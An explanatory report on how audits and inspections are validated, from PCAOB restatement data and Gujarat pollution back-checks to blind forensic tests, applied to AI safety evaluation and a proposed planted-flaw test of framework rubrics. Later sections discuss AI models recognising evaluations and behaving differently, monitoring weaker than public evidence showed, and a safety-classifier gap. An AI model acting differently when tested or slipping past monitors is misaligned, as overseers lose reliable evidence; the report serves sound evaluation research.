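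The inspections have errors of their own, which would make good measures look weaker than they are. Inspectors examine only parts of each audit, so some of the audits they passed were probably deficient in other areas. They also record only whether an audit was deficient, so they record a narrow pass the same way as an excellent audit. The PCAOB's preference for inspecting risky audits could also have distorted the results, but the results still held after a statistical adjustment for how it chose audits.

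*Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, also found little existing evidence that the common measures were valid, and compared them with audits that had led to legal action. According to Doxey and colleagues, restatements were the best predictor of enforcement cases in that study. Restatements are therefore among the better public measures by two different standards, but the inspection data show that they are a poor guide to any single audit.

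### Deficient audits and wrong accounts

The PCAOB's chair called a deficiency rate of 46% "unacceptably high", and US senators described it as "atrocious". The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, takes a different view. Its analysis, *Do PCAOB Inspection Deficiencies Signal a Firm's Audit Quality* (Teitelbaum, 2024), covers 4,668 inspected audits from 2009 to 2022, all by US firms that the PCAOB inspects annually. The PCAOB found 1,451 of these audits deficient (31%), but only 37 of the 4,668 (0.8%) resulted in a Big R restatement.

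Inspections uncover far more deficient audits than restatements. Doxey and colleagues cite 4,412 deficient audits and 233 restatements between 2004 and 2021. In 2025, one of 312 inspected audits led to a restatement, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*.

Inspectors review selected parts of the auditor's work and do not audit the company again, so an inspection that leads to no restatement is weak evidence that the accounts were right. The PCAOB's *Inspection Procedures* warns that an inspection report gives no assurance that the accounts are free of problems the report doesn't describe. Teitelbaum's conclusion that inspections confirm auditors' opinions 99% of the time therefore goes too far.

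Inspectors mostly choose risky audits, so the 46% deficiency rate can't be applied to audits in general, and the PCAOB says its reports are not meant as a "balanced report card or overall rating tool". Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) describes a "remarkable" improvement in the largest firms' results between the 2024 and 2025 inspections. Audits may have improved that fast, but results could also improve if inspectors became more lenient or chose easier cases.

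Regulators and some researchers are partly measuring different things when they assess audits. An international group of audit regulators says its members judge whether the auditor did the work needed to detect a material error if there was one, not whether the accounts were wrong. Doxey and colleagues think this makes the means more important than the end. They define audit quality as how accurately and reliably audits identify material misstatements for the people who rely on them.

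By this standard, American audits look good. Doxey and colleagues measured how many public companies' accounts for the financial years 2005 to 2022 later needed a Big R restatement. The share fell from about 8.5% for 2005 to between 1% and 2% in recent years, and averaged about 3.1%, below the 5% benchmark. Announcements of these restatements cost investors only about 0.025% of the market's total value in a typical year.

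The team also asked 17 members of company audit committees, who oversee the hiring of auditors, to choose between pairs of imaginary audit teams. A record of accurate opinions influenced their choices more than any other quality, although its lead over good communication was not statistically significant. When the more accurate team was worse in all five other respects, only five of the 17 chose it. The experiment gives some idea of what committee members value, but not of whether real audits are accurate. In separate interviews, 19 of 20 committee members said that audit quality was high, but they were not neutral, since many of them had chosen the auditors concerned.

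Doxey and colleagues consider the objection that, if audits are judged by outcomes, an auditor who approves every set of accounts without doing any work will usually be right, because most accounts contain no material error. They reply that people object to such an auditor because the next error would go unnoticed, which is itself a concern about accuracy. The reply works for an auditor with a long record that includes some clients with faulty accounts, but a short record of correct opinions can't distinguish a careful auditor from an idle one.

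Even a long record reflects the clients as well as the auditor:

Chance that audited accounts are wrong = chance that they were wrong before the audit × chance that the audit failed to correct them

If 8% of one auditor's clients prepare faulty accounts and the auditor misses half of them, 4% of the audited accounts are wrong. If 40% of another auditor's clients prepare faulty accounts and the auditor misses a tenth of them, 4% are wrong there too. The difference may not matter to investors who only want to know whether they can trust the accounts, but it should matter to a regulator deciding which audit methods to require, because the second auditor is a fifth as likely to miss an error.

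### Estimating the errors nobody found

Restatement rates include only the errors that someone discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated how many remain hidden by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. About a fifth of large American public companies used Andersen in 2001. After the Enron scandal, they all had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for problems left by Andersen. Journalists and short sellers also examined these companies more closely.

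The estimate needs two assumptions. Before the scandal, misconduct must have been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies. Afterwards, the extra scrutiny must have exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients. The share of misconduct that normally comes to light is then:

Detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

The team compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The published estimates imply that about 51 of the former Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 of the others (4.9%) restated their accounts for reasons other than clerical error. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a detection rate of about 34%. The team repeated the calculation for three other measures of misconduct:

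| Measure | Cases | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor helped to reveal | 21 | 29% |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Accounting enforcement cases by the US securities regulator | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues based their main estimate on the first two measures, because new auditors were most likely to expose those kinds of misconduct. The estimated detection rate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. From 1998 to 2005, an average of 13.5% of large companies had misstated their accounts in a given year and were later caught. Dividing by 0.33 gives an estimate of 41% for all large companies that misstated their accounts, whether or not they were caught. The same calculation for securities fraud gives about 10%. The securities frauds are alleged, since the cases settled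 before any court ruled on them.

The team calls its estimate of hidden fraud a minimum because the true detection rate was even lower if the extra scrutiny missed some misconduct. That depends on the first assumption, which has fairly good support. Andersen's clients did not differ significantly from other companies on measures of detected fraud for 1998 to 2000. When the team repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups restated their accounts at similar rates.

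The estimated detection rate of 34% for restatements may be too low. For 1998 to 2000, 16.4% of Andersen's clients and 13.7% of other companies had restatements. The difference could easily be chance, but if it reflected a real difference in misconduct, the detection rate would rise to about 40%. Nervous new auditors may also have insisted on correcting debatable figures that another auditor would have accepted. If so, some of the extra restatements were not hidden errors, and the method overestimates how many errors normally go undetected.

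Doxey and colleagues point out that even if the true rate of misstatement were double the observed rate, it would be below 5% in most years. But if the estimate is right and only a third of errors come to light, the true rate is triple the observed one. The average would be about 9%, and the recent rate would be 3% to 6% rather than 1% to 2%.

Doxey and colleagues doubt that a figure from before the 2002 reforms applies today. They also argue that if errors were common, changes of auditor and management, recessions and regulators' questions would have exposed more of them. In one study they cite, letters from the securities regulator covering 6,702 company-years led to only about 211 restatements. When researchers surveyed executives directly about fraud in their financial statements over the previous five years, none admitted to any. An indirect method that protected their anonymity gave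 an estimate of 12.4%, with a 90% interval from 1.2% to 23.6%. Observed restatements therefore give a minimum error rate, and the true rate could plausibly be above or below the 5% benchmark.

### Warnings before a restatement

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 American law that created the PCAOB, allows a more direct test of whether warnings come before trouble. Section 404 of the act requires companies to report serious weaknesses in their internal controls, the procedures meant to keep their accounts accurate. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404*, studied companies that had restated their accounts because of such weaknesses, and examined the control reports issued with the original, faulty accounts.

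Every company in the sample had a weakness, so the share that reported one is the sensitivity of the reports. Rice and Weber put it at 32.4% in a summary of the study. The other companies had said that their controls were effective, and the share reporting a weakness fell over time. The American Accounting Association describes a similar result from a later count of 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported weaknesses beforehand, and another 314 acknowledged them only when they restated, so about 30% of the companies that admitted a weakness did so in time to warn investors.

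The sample can't show how often companies with sound controls report a weakness by mistake. It may also make the reports look worse than they are. A company that found a weakness early and corrected its figures before publishing them would not have needed a restatement, so the study would have left it out.

Some weaknesses probably went unreported by choice, since reporting depended on incentives as well as skill. Companies that needed outside capital were less likely to report their weaknesses, as were those that paid their auditor more for other services. Reports were more likely when the auditor put in more effort, or when the auditor or management had recently changed. DeAngelo's two probabilities therefore need separate tests, because a better method of finding weaknesses will not make auditors report the ones they already know about.

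The penalties did little to encourage companies to report weaknesses in their controls. Rice, Weber and Wu, in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth* (2015), found no evidence that companies, managers or auditors were more likely to be punished after a restatement if they had failed to report a weakness. Companies that had reported one were more likely to face class-action lawsuits and to lose managers and auditors. The earlier report may have made it harder for managers to say they hadn't known. An AI developer could face the same problem if admitting a weak safeguard exposed it to more blame than staying silent.

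### Governance ratings and later trouble

After the Enron scandal, several firms sold ratings of how well companies were governed, and some claimed their ratings could warn investors of future disasters. In *Rating the ratings*, Daines, Gow and Larcker (2010) tested whether commercial ratings predicted later outcomes and concluded that the ratings did not give shareholders useful information.

In a 2008 working paper, Daines and colleagues compared four company ratings available at the end of 2005. Three covered corporate governance in general, and the fourth, from Audit Integrity, focused on the risk of misleading accounts. Two of the general ratings, from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and GovernanceMetrics International (GMI), had a correlation of 0.48. The other five pairs had correlations between −0.01 and 0.08, so in those pairs a company's rating from one firm was almost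 no guide to its rating from the other.

The GMI and Audit Integrity ratings had a statistically significant association with later restatements. To test whether the association was useful, the team predicted restatements among 1,489 companies, 108 of which restated their accounts. The team first used only ordinary financial data, then added the GMI rating. Both times, it flagged companies whose estimated chance of a restatement was above 10%.

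| Result | Financial data only | With the GMI rating |
|---|---|---|
| Companies flagged | 98 | 240 |
| Restating companies caught, out of 108 | 11 | 28 |
| Other companies flagged, out of 1,381 | 87 | 212 |
| Share of alarms that were true | 11% | 12% |
| All companies classified correctly | 87.6% | 80.4% |

The rating more than doubled the number of restatements caught, but false alarms rose almost as fast. Lowering the threshold without the rating might have had much the same effect. Comparing areas under the curve with and without the rating would show whether it improved the ranking of companies. Predicting that no company would restate would have been correct about 92.7% of the time but would have caught no restatements.

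The Audit Integrity rating did better on lawsuits. Adding it raised the number of sued companies caught from 34 to 43 out of 191, but also produced 28 more false alarms. That trade is worthwhile for an investor who considers a miss more than about three times as costly as a false alarm. Even these results are probably too favourable, because the team fitted and tested its predictions on the same companies.

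Companies with higher Audit Integrity ratings tended to have higher profits and better share returns, but the ISS rating predicted almost nothing about company performance. ISS said it had weighted its 64 variables by their correlation with companies' risk and past performance. A formula chosen this way can fit the past well without predicting the future. ISS also sold advice on how shareholders should vote, but its ratings of companies had little relation to that advice.

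ISS's scores for companies' takeover defences also seemed unstable. The 2005 and 2006 scores correlated at only 0.25, although such defences usually change slowly. Scores from another rating firm, The Corporate Library, correlated at 0.94 over the same period. ISS changed its scoring method from time to time, so some companies' scores may have changed even though their defences stayed the same.

A rating can also do poorly because the outcome used to test it is a poor measure. A well-governed company may be more likely to find and correct its own errors, and so have more restatements than a worse company that doesn't check. Lawsuits and profits have different flaws, which is a good reason to test a rating against several outcomes. ISS's ratings did poorly on nearly all the outcomes tested.

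### What carries over to AI

The closest AI equivalent of a restatement would be a developer's correction of a factual claim about its own safety work, such as a claim that it had completed a test before releasing a model. Researchers could check whether highly rated developers needed fewer corrections. Such a study would need developers to have a clear duty to publish corrections, like the duty that made it possible to count financial restatements.

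Accounts mostly describe what has already happened, so an auditor can compare them with bank records and invoices. Much of a safety judgement can't be checked this way, because a safety framework also contains predictions, for example that certain safeguards will be enough for a model that doesn't exist yet. If no disaster follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the danger may never have arisen.

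Severe AI failures may also be too rare to test a rating. The working paper on audit measures could draw on 55,736 company-years of American accounts, whereas ratings of AI safety cover about a dozen developers. Suppose six well-run developers each have a 0.5% chance of a severe failure every year, and six badly run ones each have a 2% chance. Over ten years, there is a 30% chance that none of the badly run developers has a failure, and a 26% chance that at least one of the well-run ones does. A rating that separated the two groups perfectly could therefore easily look useless, or even seem to rank them in the wrong order. If all twelve went five years without a severe failure, the record would still be compatible with an annual risk of nearly 5% for each developer.

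The outcomes may also come too late. In Doxey and colleagues' data, material errors went uncorrected for about a year and a half on average. By then, an AI developer might have replaced the audited model. Investors can usually recover from a few bad audits while researchers collect data, but a regulator can't wait for several catastrophes to learn which safety ratings work.

Smaller incidents are more frequent and happen sooner. Using them as a criterion assumes that developers with many minor incidents are also at greatest risk of a severe failure. That may be wrong if, for instance, minor incidents come mostly from widely used products while the greatest dangers come from models a company uses only internally. Aobdia could check how well restatements indicated audit quality because inspectors had already examined thousands of audits in confidence. AI researchers would need a similar set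 of inspections to tell which minor incidents are worth counting.

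## Re-inspections and field experiments on auditors

A regulator can check whether an audit was right by sending a more thorough second team to measure the same thing soon afterwards, without waiting for a disaster or even a restatement. It can then treat the difference between the two results as an estimate of the first team's error.

The second team can miss things too. If both teams search independently and list the problems they find, the overlap between the lists gives an estimate of how many problems there are:

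Estimated total = problems found by the first team × problems found by the second team ÷ problems found by both

Suppose one team finds 20 problems, a second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so it presumably found about half of all problems. That puts the total at about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. As with Mills's seeded bugs, the estimate is too low if both teams find mainly the easy problems.

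### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. A private auditor visits in each of three seasons, takes samples of waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The rules are strict on paper. The regulator recertifies auditors every two years and can decertify those who file false reports, and no audit firm may work for the same plant more than three years in a row.

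But the plants chose and paid their own auditors. The plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. The team randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which lasted two years and changed four things:

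1. The team assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of one of these "back-checks" but not which plants the colleges would visit.
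4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The other plants stayed under the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at a sample of those plants, which did not affect anyone's pay. Duflo and colleagues could then compare reported pollution with re-measured pollution under both systems.

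### What the back-checks found

The legal limit for dust in chimney gases was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants as just inside the limit (75% to 100% of it) and only 7% as above it. The back-checks found 19% just inside and 59% above. Under the new system, auditors still reported 39% of plants as just inside the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks, so false reporting fell but did not stop.

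For all pollutants together, back-checks under the old system found 44.3% of readings above the limit, while the auditors reported about 15.5%. Even if every violation they reported was real, their sensitivity was at most 35% (15.5 ÷ 44.3). The new system reduced the gap between the auditors and the back-checks from 28.8 percentage points to about 5.4. If violations were equally common under both systems, the maximum sensitivity rises to about 88%.

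When the team measured emissions again about six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants under the new system. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the overall difference, and limiting the influence of the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

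The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Those plants risked the most severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. In the regulator's records, inspections that found pollution above ten times the limit led to a closure warning or the loss of utilities more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for pollution below one and a half times the limit.

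### Honest reports from an unchanged instrument

Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system, so the improvement was not just a result of better auditors being drawn to that system. The firms already knew how to measure pollution, so the old system's main fault was that it gave them little reason to report what they would have found.

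Plants may also have polluted less on audit days, which would explain some of the gap between the two sets of readings. They knew when the auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment, whereas the back-checks came without warning. This can't explain most of the gap, because plants under the new system also knew their audit dates, and the gap nearly closed for them.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system received all of them. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although the team did not randomize when it started. The bonus formula averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the back-checks, so a reading that was too high for one pollutant could offset one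 that was too low for another. The formula therefore rewarded auditors for having no overall bias, which is easier than getting each reading right.

None of this tests the measuring equipment, because auditors and back-checkers used the same technology and standard procedures. If the equipment had read 20% too low, both sets of readings would have been too low by the same amount and would still have agreed. Duflo and colleagues could largely take the equipment for granted because chemists had other ways to check it.

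If AI regulators copied Gujarat's reform and had a central fund pay randomly assigned auditors to grade safety frameworks, they would probably get more honest grades. But those grades would come from a rubric that nobody has yet shown can separate good frameworks from bad ones. Regulators therefore need both the reform, which improves reporting in DeAngelo's terms, and planted flaws, which test discovery.

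The reform cost an estimated $1,300 per plant, against tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300. Duflo and colleagues caution that it ran for only two years and that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Inspections that auditors can predict

Gujarat's auditors could not tell which readings the colleges would check, but staff at large accounting firms have often been able to guess which of their audits the firm's own inspectors would choose. Aobdia and Petacchi found that teams put extra effort into those audits, which made a good inspection rating more likely. There is some evidence that the extra effort also improved the client's financial reporting that year.

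The team's effort fell back to its earlier level after a good rating. If the rating was bad, the team worked harder for the same client in later years and the client's reporting improved, provided that the PCAOB had not found the firm's inspection programme deficient.

Inspectors can therefore judge every audit they see correctly and still give a misleading picture of the firm. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits a year, of which 30% are normally deficient. Inspectors choose 100 audits whose teams expected to be inspected andworked harder, which halved the deficiency rate in that group to 15%. The inspectors correctly report that 15 of the 100 are deficient. Among the other 900, 270 are deficient, so the true rate for the firm is 28.5%, nearly twice the reported rate.

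Waiting until the work is finished and then choosing at random what to inspect would correct this error, but more careful inspection would not. An AI regulator could do the same by requesting a developer's records from a few randomly chosen weeks in the past year, instead of announcing in advance which tests it plans to review.

### Declared and blind samples

In proficiency testing, laboratories have to analyse samples whose contents the organisers know. Most of these tests are "declared", meaning the analysts know they are being tested but not what the sample contains. In a blind test, the sample arrives disguised as ordinary work.

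*A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, from veterinary science, explains how a laboratory can appear more accurate than it normally is when it knows it is being tested. Analysts usually measure a real sample once, but they may measure a test sample several times and report the average. Averaging four readings halves the random error. If a laboratory's single readings have a standard deviation of 10% around the true value, and an error of more than 15% counts as a failure, it would fail about 13% of the time with single readings but only 0.3% with averages of four. There are also anecdotes about laboratories that stop other work and recalibrate their instruments when a test sample arrives.

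Forensic laboratories have the same problem. Their declared tests usually come from an outside supplier and don't resemble real evidence in packaging or paperwork, which *Blind testing in firearms* notes may inflate accuracy rates. The Houston Forensic Science Center therefore runs blind tests alongside the declared ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center's staff first studied how evidence reaches each section, from toxicology to fingerprints, so that the invented cases would look real. Because a blind case goes through the laboratory like any other, it also tests the steps before and after the analysis, where a sample can be mislabelled or lost.

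The direction of the bias is clear enough, but its size is not. To measure it, the same laboratories would have to analyse matching samples under both conditions. Anecdotes about special treatment are not enough. A declared test is still useful when a laboratory fails it. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares such tests to calibration checks, where passing doesn't guarantee accurate measurements in the field but failing rules out any claim to accuracy.

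AI models can also recognise tests and may behave differently when they do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being evaluated may have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

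### New York's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of the automated tools employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews, according to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper.

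*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors re-examined 32 companies the city had already reviewed. The city had found one problem, and the state auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the city had missed.

If all 18 findings are correct, the city caught one violation in 18, or about 6%. If the city was right and only five of the state's 17 findings are correct, it caught one in six, or about 17%. The city therefore missed most violations in its reviews unless nearly all of the state's findings are wrong.

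The comparison can't give a more exact figure, because the 17 are possible violations and several may belong to the same company. The overlap formula can't be used either, because no problem appears on both lists and the formula would divide by zero. Some violations may well be on neither list, since the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or did not post their bias audits, and the state auditors may have had the same trouble.

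The figures also don't include a measure of false alarms, which would require knowing which of the 32 companies fully complied with the law. The comparison covers only compliance, so it doesn't show whether the hiring tools were biased. An employer could satisfy both sets of officials by posting a badly done bias audit.

The state auditors also made 12 test calls to see how the city handled complaints, and only three went to the right place, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. This test was smaller but had better ground truth, because the callers knew in advance where each complaint should go. With 12 calls, the true share of correctly routed calls could plausibly be from about 5% to 57%, but even 57% would be poor for a service that only has to pass a complaint to the right office.

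### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August risk report covers its models from February to July 2026. The section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, presents its argument as eight numbered claims. These include that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unnoticed severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The company rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

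In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

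How much their agreement shows depends on their reason for it. If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, "low" is the right answer whether or not the company can detect misalignment, so the rating is not evidence that the company's methods work. Testing the methods would require a model that is both capable and misaligned, or at least a convincing imitation of one, to see whether they produce a higher rating.

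Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report and did not rerun Anthropic's tests or examine its models, so the review, unlike Gujarat's back-checks, was also not a second measurement.

They did, however, see some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who graded the monitoring from the public report alone would probably have rated it too highly. This is only one case, and they changed their opinion rather than measuring an error, such as the share of misbehaviour that the monitoring missed. It is still some of the most direct evidence so far of a gap between the safety evidence a company publishes and what it shows reviewers in private.

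Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments, none of them to its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a company with a veto can block unfavourable reviews, so the published ones may be unusually favourable. Gujarat's plants had similar power under the old system because they could choose a more lenient auditor.

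METR had much more access for two further publications in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this risk. Two assessors can thus agree on a broad risk rating and still disagree about whether a model has crossed a warning threshold.

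More access did not make the evidence easier for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their work. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A third team with the same access might therefore reach a different conclusion.

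Pollution is measured in milligrams, so a back-checker in Gujarat could compare a second reading directly with the auditor's. AI risk is harder to re-inspect. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that others could cleanly verify. A second auditor checking a risk rating of "low" would therefore mostly be adding another opinion.

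Some narrower claims in a risk report would be easier to re-measure. According to the same blog post, Anthropic retrospectively made an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks more severe after disclosing a gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous uses. It had failed to notice the gap for eleven months. Houston's method would suit a safeguard like this. Outside testers could regularly slip harmless imitations of dangerous requests into ordinary traffic, without warning the staff responsible, and count how many got through. They might find such a gap much sooner.

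## How to test a safety-framework rubric on documents of known quality

No published study seems to have tested a rubric by planting flaws in safety frameworks, model cards (the fact sheets that companies publish about their models) or AI safety cases. Seven searches of preprints found none, but they could have missed a study published elsewhere or one on risk reports. Nobody therefore knows the sensitivity or specificity of the existing framework ratings. A first test would not need companies' cooperation, because the frameworks are public.

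### The nearest published work

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) came closest to such a test. It used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems in areas the EU AI Act treats as high-risk, such as credit scoring. Before writing each excerpt, the model planned whether and how the system would breach one article of the Act. Two-thirds of the plans included a breach.

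The team used the median score of three legal experts as the answer key, rather than the plans, because the model might not have followed the plans. The key therefore depended on opinion, and the experts did not always agree. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.65, and one excerpt received scores of 1, 5 and 5 on a five-point scale of probable compliance.

Ten language models then scored the excerpts. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120. o3 mini ranked the excerpts much as the experts did (a rank correlation of 0.80) but scored 54% of them higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. A regulator using o3 mini with a fixed pass mark would approve too many documents, so a rubric test should check strictness as well as ranking.

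Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, ran eight online questionnaires on six invented AI systems, each meant to fall under a different branch of the Act. They did not set a definitive correct answer for every output, because how the law applies depends on detailed facts. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists many faults in a real safety case, including poorly defined terms and an incomplete main claim. Nobody had planted these faults, so the review can't show what share of all the faults the reviewers found.

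### Making the copies

The following design is illustrative, and its results are invented. It tests the SaferAI rubric that Stelling and colleagues used, starting from nine real frameworks and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025).

METR wrote its draft for a hypothetical developer and released it into the public domain, so anyone may alter it and publish the copies. The November 2025 version marks which passages come from the EU's Code of Practice, from California's SB 53 or from neither, so researchers can see which legal requirement a deletion affects. Researchers would have to fill in the draft's placeholders before the test, or raters would count those as flaws. METR does not believe the draft is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, but the test can still use it because "sound" here means only that nobody has planted a flaw.

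The researchers make five versions of each document:

| Version | What changes | What a good rubric should do |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Nothing | Supply the reference scores |
| Reworded | The wording, but no commitment | Keep every score the same |
| Padded | A third more text, with no new commitment | Keep every score the same |
| Deleted | One commitment disappears | Lower the matching criterion and no other |
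| Softened | One "will" becomes "may" | Lower the matching criterion, usually by less, and no other |

The reworded copies show whether raters react to a change in wording alone. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a language-model judge that correctly classified an AI agent's behaviour as safe in all three runs. When the researchers replaced words in the judge's safety policy with synonyms, it classified the same behaviour as unsafe. They chose the case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are. But it does suggest rewording the rubric, as well as the documents, in some runs.

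Real revisions to safety frameworks are a good source of realistic examples of weakened commitments. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework said that the company's safety case "will be updated" through further testing, but version 3.0 said that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Invented flaws can easily be too crude. When Marino and colleagues tried short prompts, the language model produced obvious and unrealistic violations.

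### Choosing what to remove

Deleting a commitment can't lower a score that is already zero. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve companies 0% for having an executive risk officer, so that criterion would be a poor target. Ten companies scored at least 50% for their rules on whether to go ahead with developing or releasing a model, so researchers would have plenty to remove. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds, the points at which a model counts as dangerous, in nine companies' policies. Researchers could remove the same kind of commitment from several documents and check whether the scores change consistently.

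One commitment can also affect several criteria. When xAI dropped a promise to let outside experts test its safeguards, its scores fell on three criteria. Other criteria are scored on the better of two alternative approaches, so deleting one approach may correctly leave the score unchanged. The researchers therefore have to list every criterion whose score should change, and by roughly how much, before any rater sees the copies.

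Deletions also have to remove every mention of the commitment. METR's draft promises access for independent evaluators in its summary and has a separate section on them. If a deletion removes only one of these passages, a rater who still gives credit for the commitment may be right.

A separate panel should check the edits. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether language models can spot flaws in machine-learning experiments. Its reviewers saw two versions of a design side by side and chose the sounder one, or "unclear". They then learned what the planted flaw was and judged whether it was valid, ambiguous or invalid. A panel of lawyers and risk managers could check framework edits the same way, and the researchers could drop any edit the panel found ambiguous. For example, adding "may" might not weaken a framework if the word only describes an uncertain future event.

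### Assigning the copies to raters

A rater who saw two versions of one document could spot the difference without using the rubric. Ten raters, working in five pairs, can avoid this by following a rotation:

| Document | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 6 | Unchanged | Reworded | Padded | Deleted | Softened |
| 2 and 7 | Reworded | Padded | Deleted | Softened | Unchanged |
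| 3 and 8 | Padded | Deleted | Softened | Unchanged | Reworded |
| 4 and 9 | Deleted | Softened | Unchanged | Reworded | Padded |
| 5 and 10 | Softened | Unchanged | Reworded | Padded | Deleted |

Every rater reads each document once and sees two copies of each version. The two raters in each pair score the copies separately, in a random order, without knowing how many contain flaws. With 65 criteria, the ten raters produce 6,500 scores.

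The rotation matters because raters differ in strictness. Two of the six legal experts in the AIReg-Bench study had biases of about −0.9 and +0.6 points on the five-point scale. If the stricter one had read all the flawed copies, the rubric would have seemed more effective than it was. Under the rotation, a strict pair lowers the average for all five versions equally, although it can still distort the comparison for a single document.

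Some raters will recognise well-known frameworks and may give credit for a deleted commitment because they remember it from the original. The researchers can remove company names and dates, forbid web searches, and ask afterwards which documents each rater recognised. METR's draft is useful for this test because it does not belong to a real company.

A language-model rater that keeps no memory between sessions can score all five versions in separate sessions, which removes differences in strictness between raters. But the model may have seen the original framework in training, so the researchers should include some documents that have never been public. Its scores can also vary from run to run, so they should repeat each run.

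### Deciding what counts as detection

The researchers could count a flaw as detected if the pair of readers given the altered copy score the matching criterion at least 15 points lower, on average, than the pair given the unchanged copy. Applying the same rule to the reworded and padded copies gives the false-alarm rate. Ten documents would provide 20 flawed and 20 sound copies to compare with the originals.

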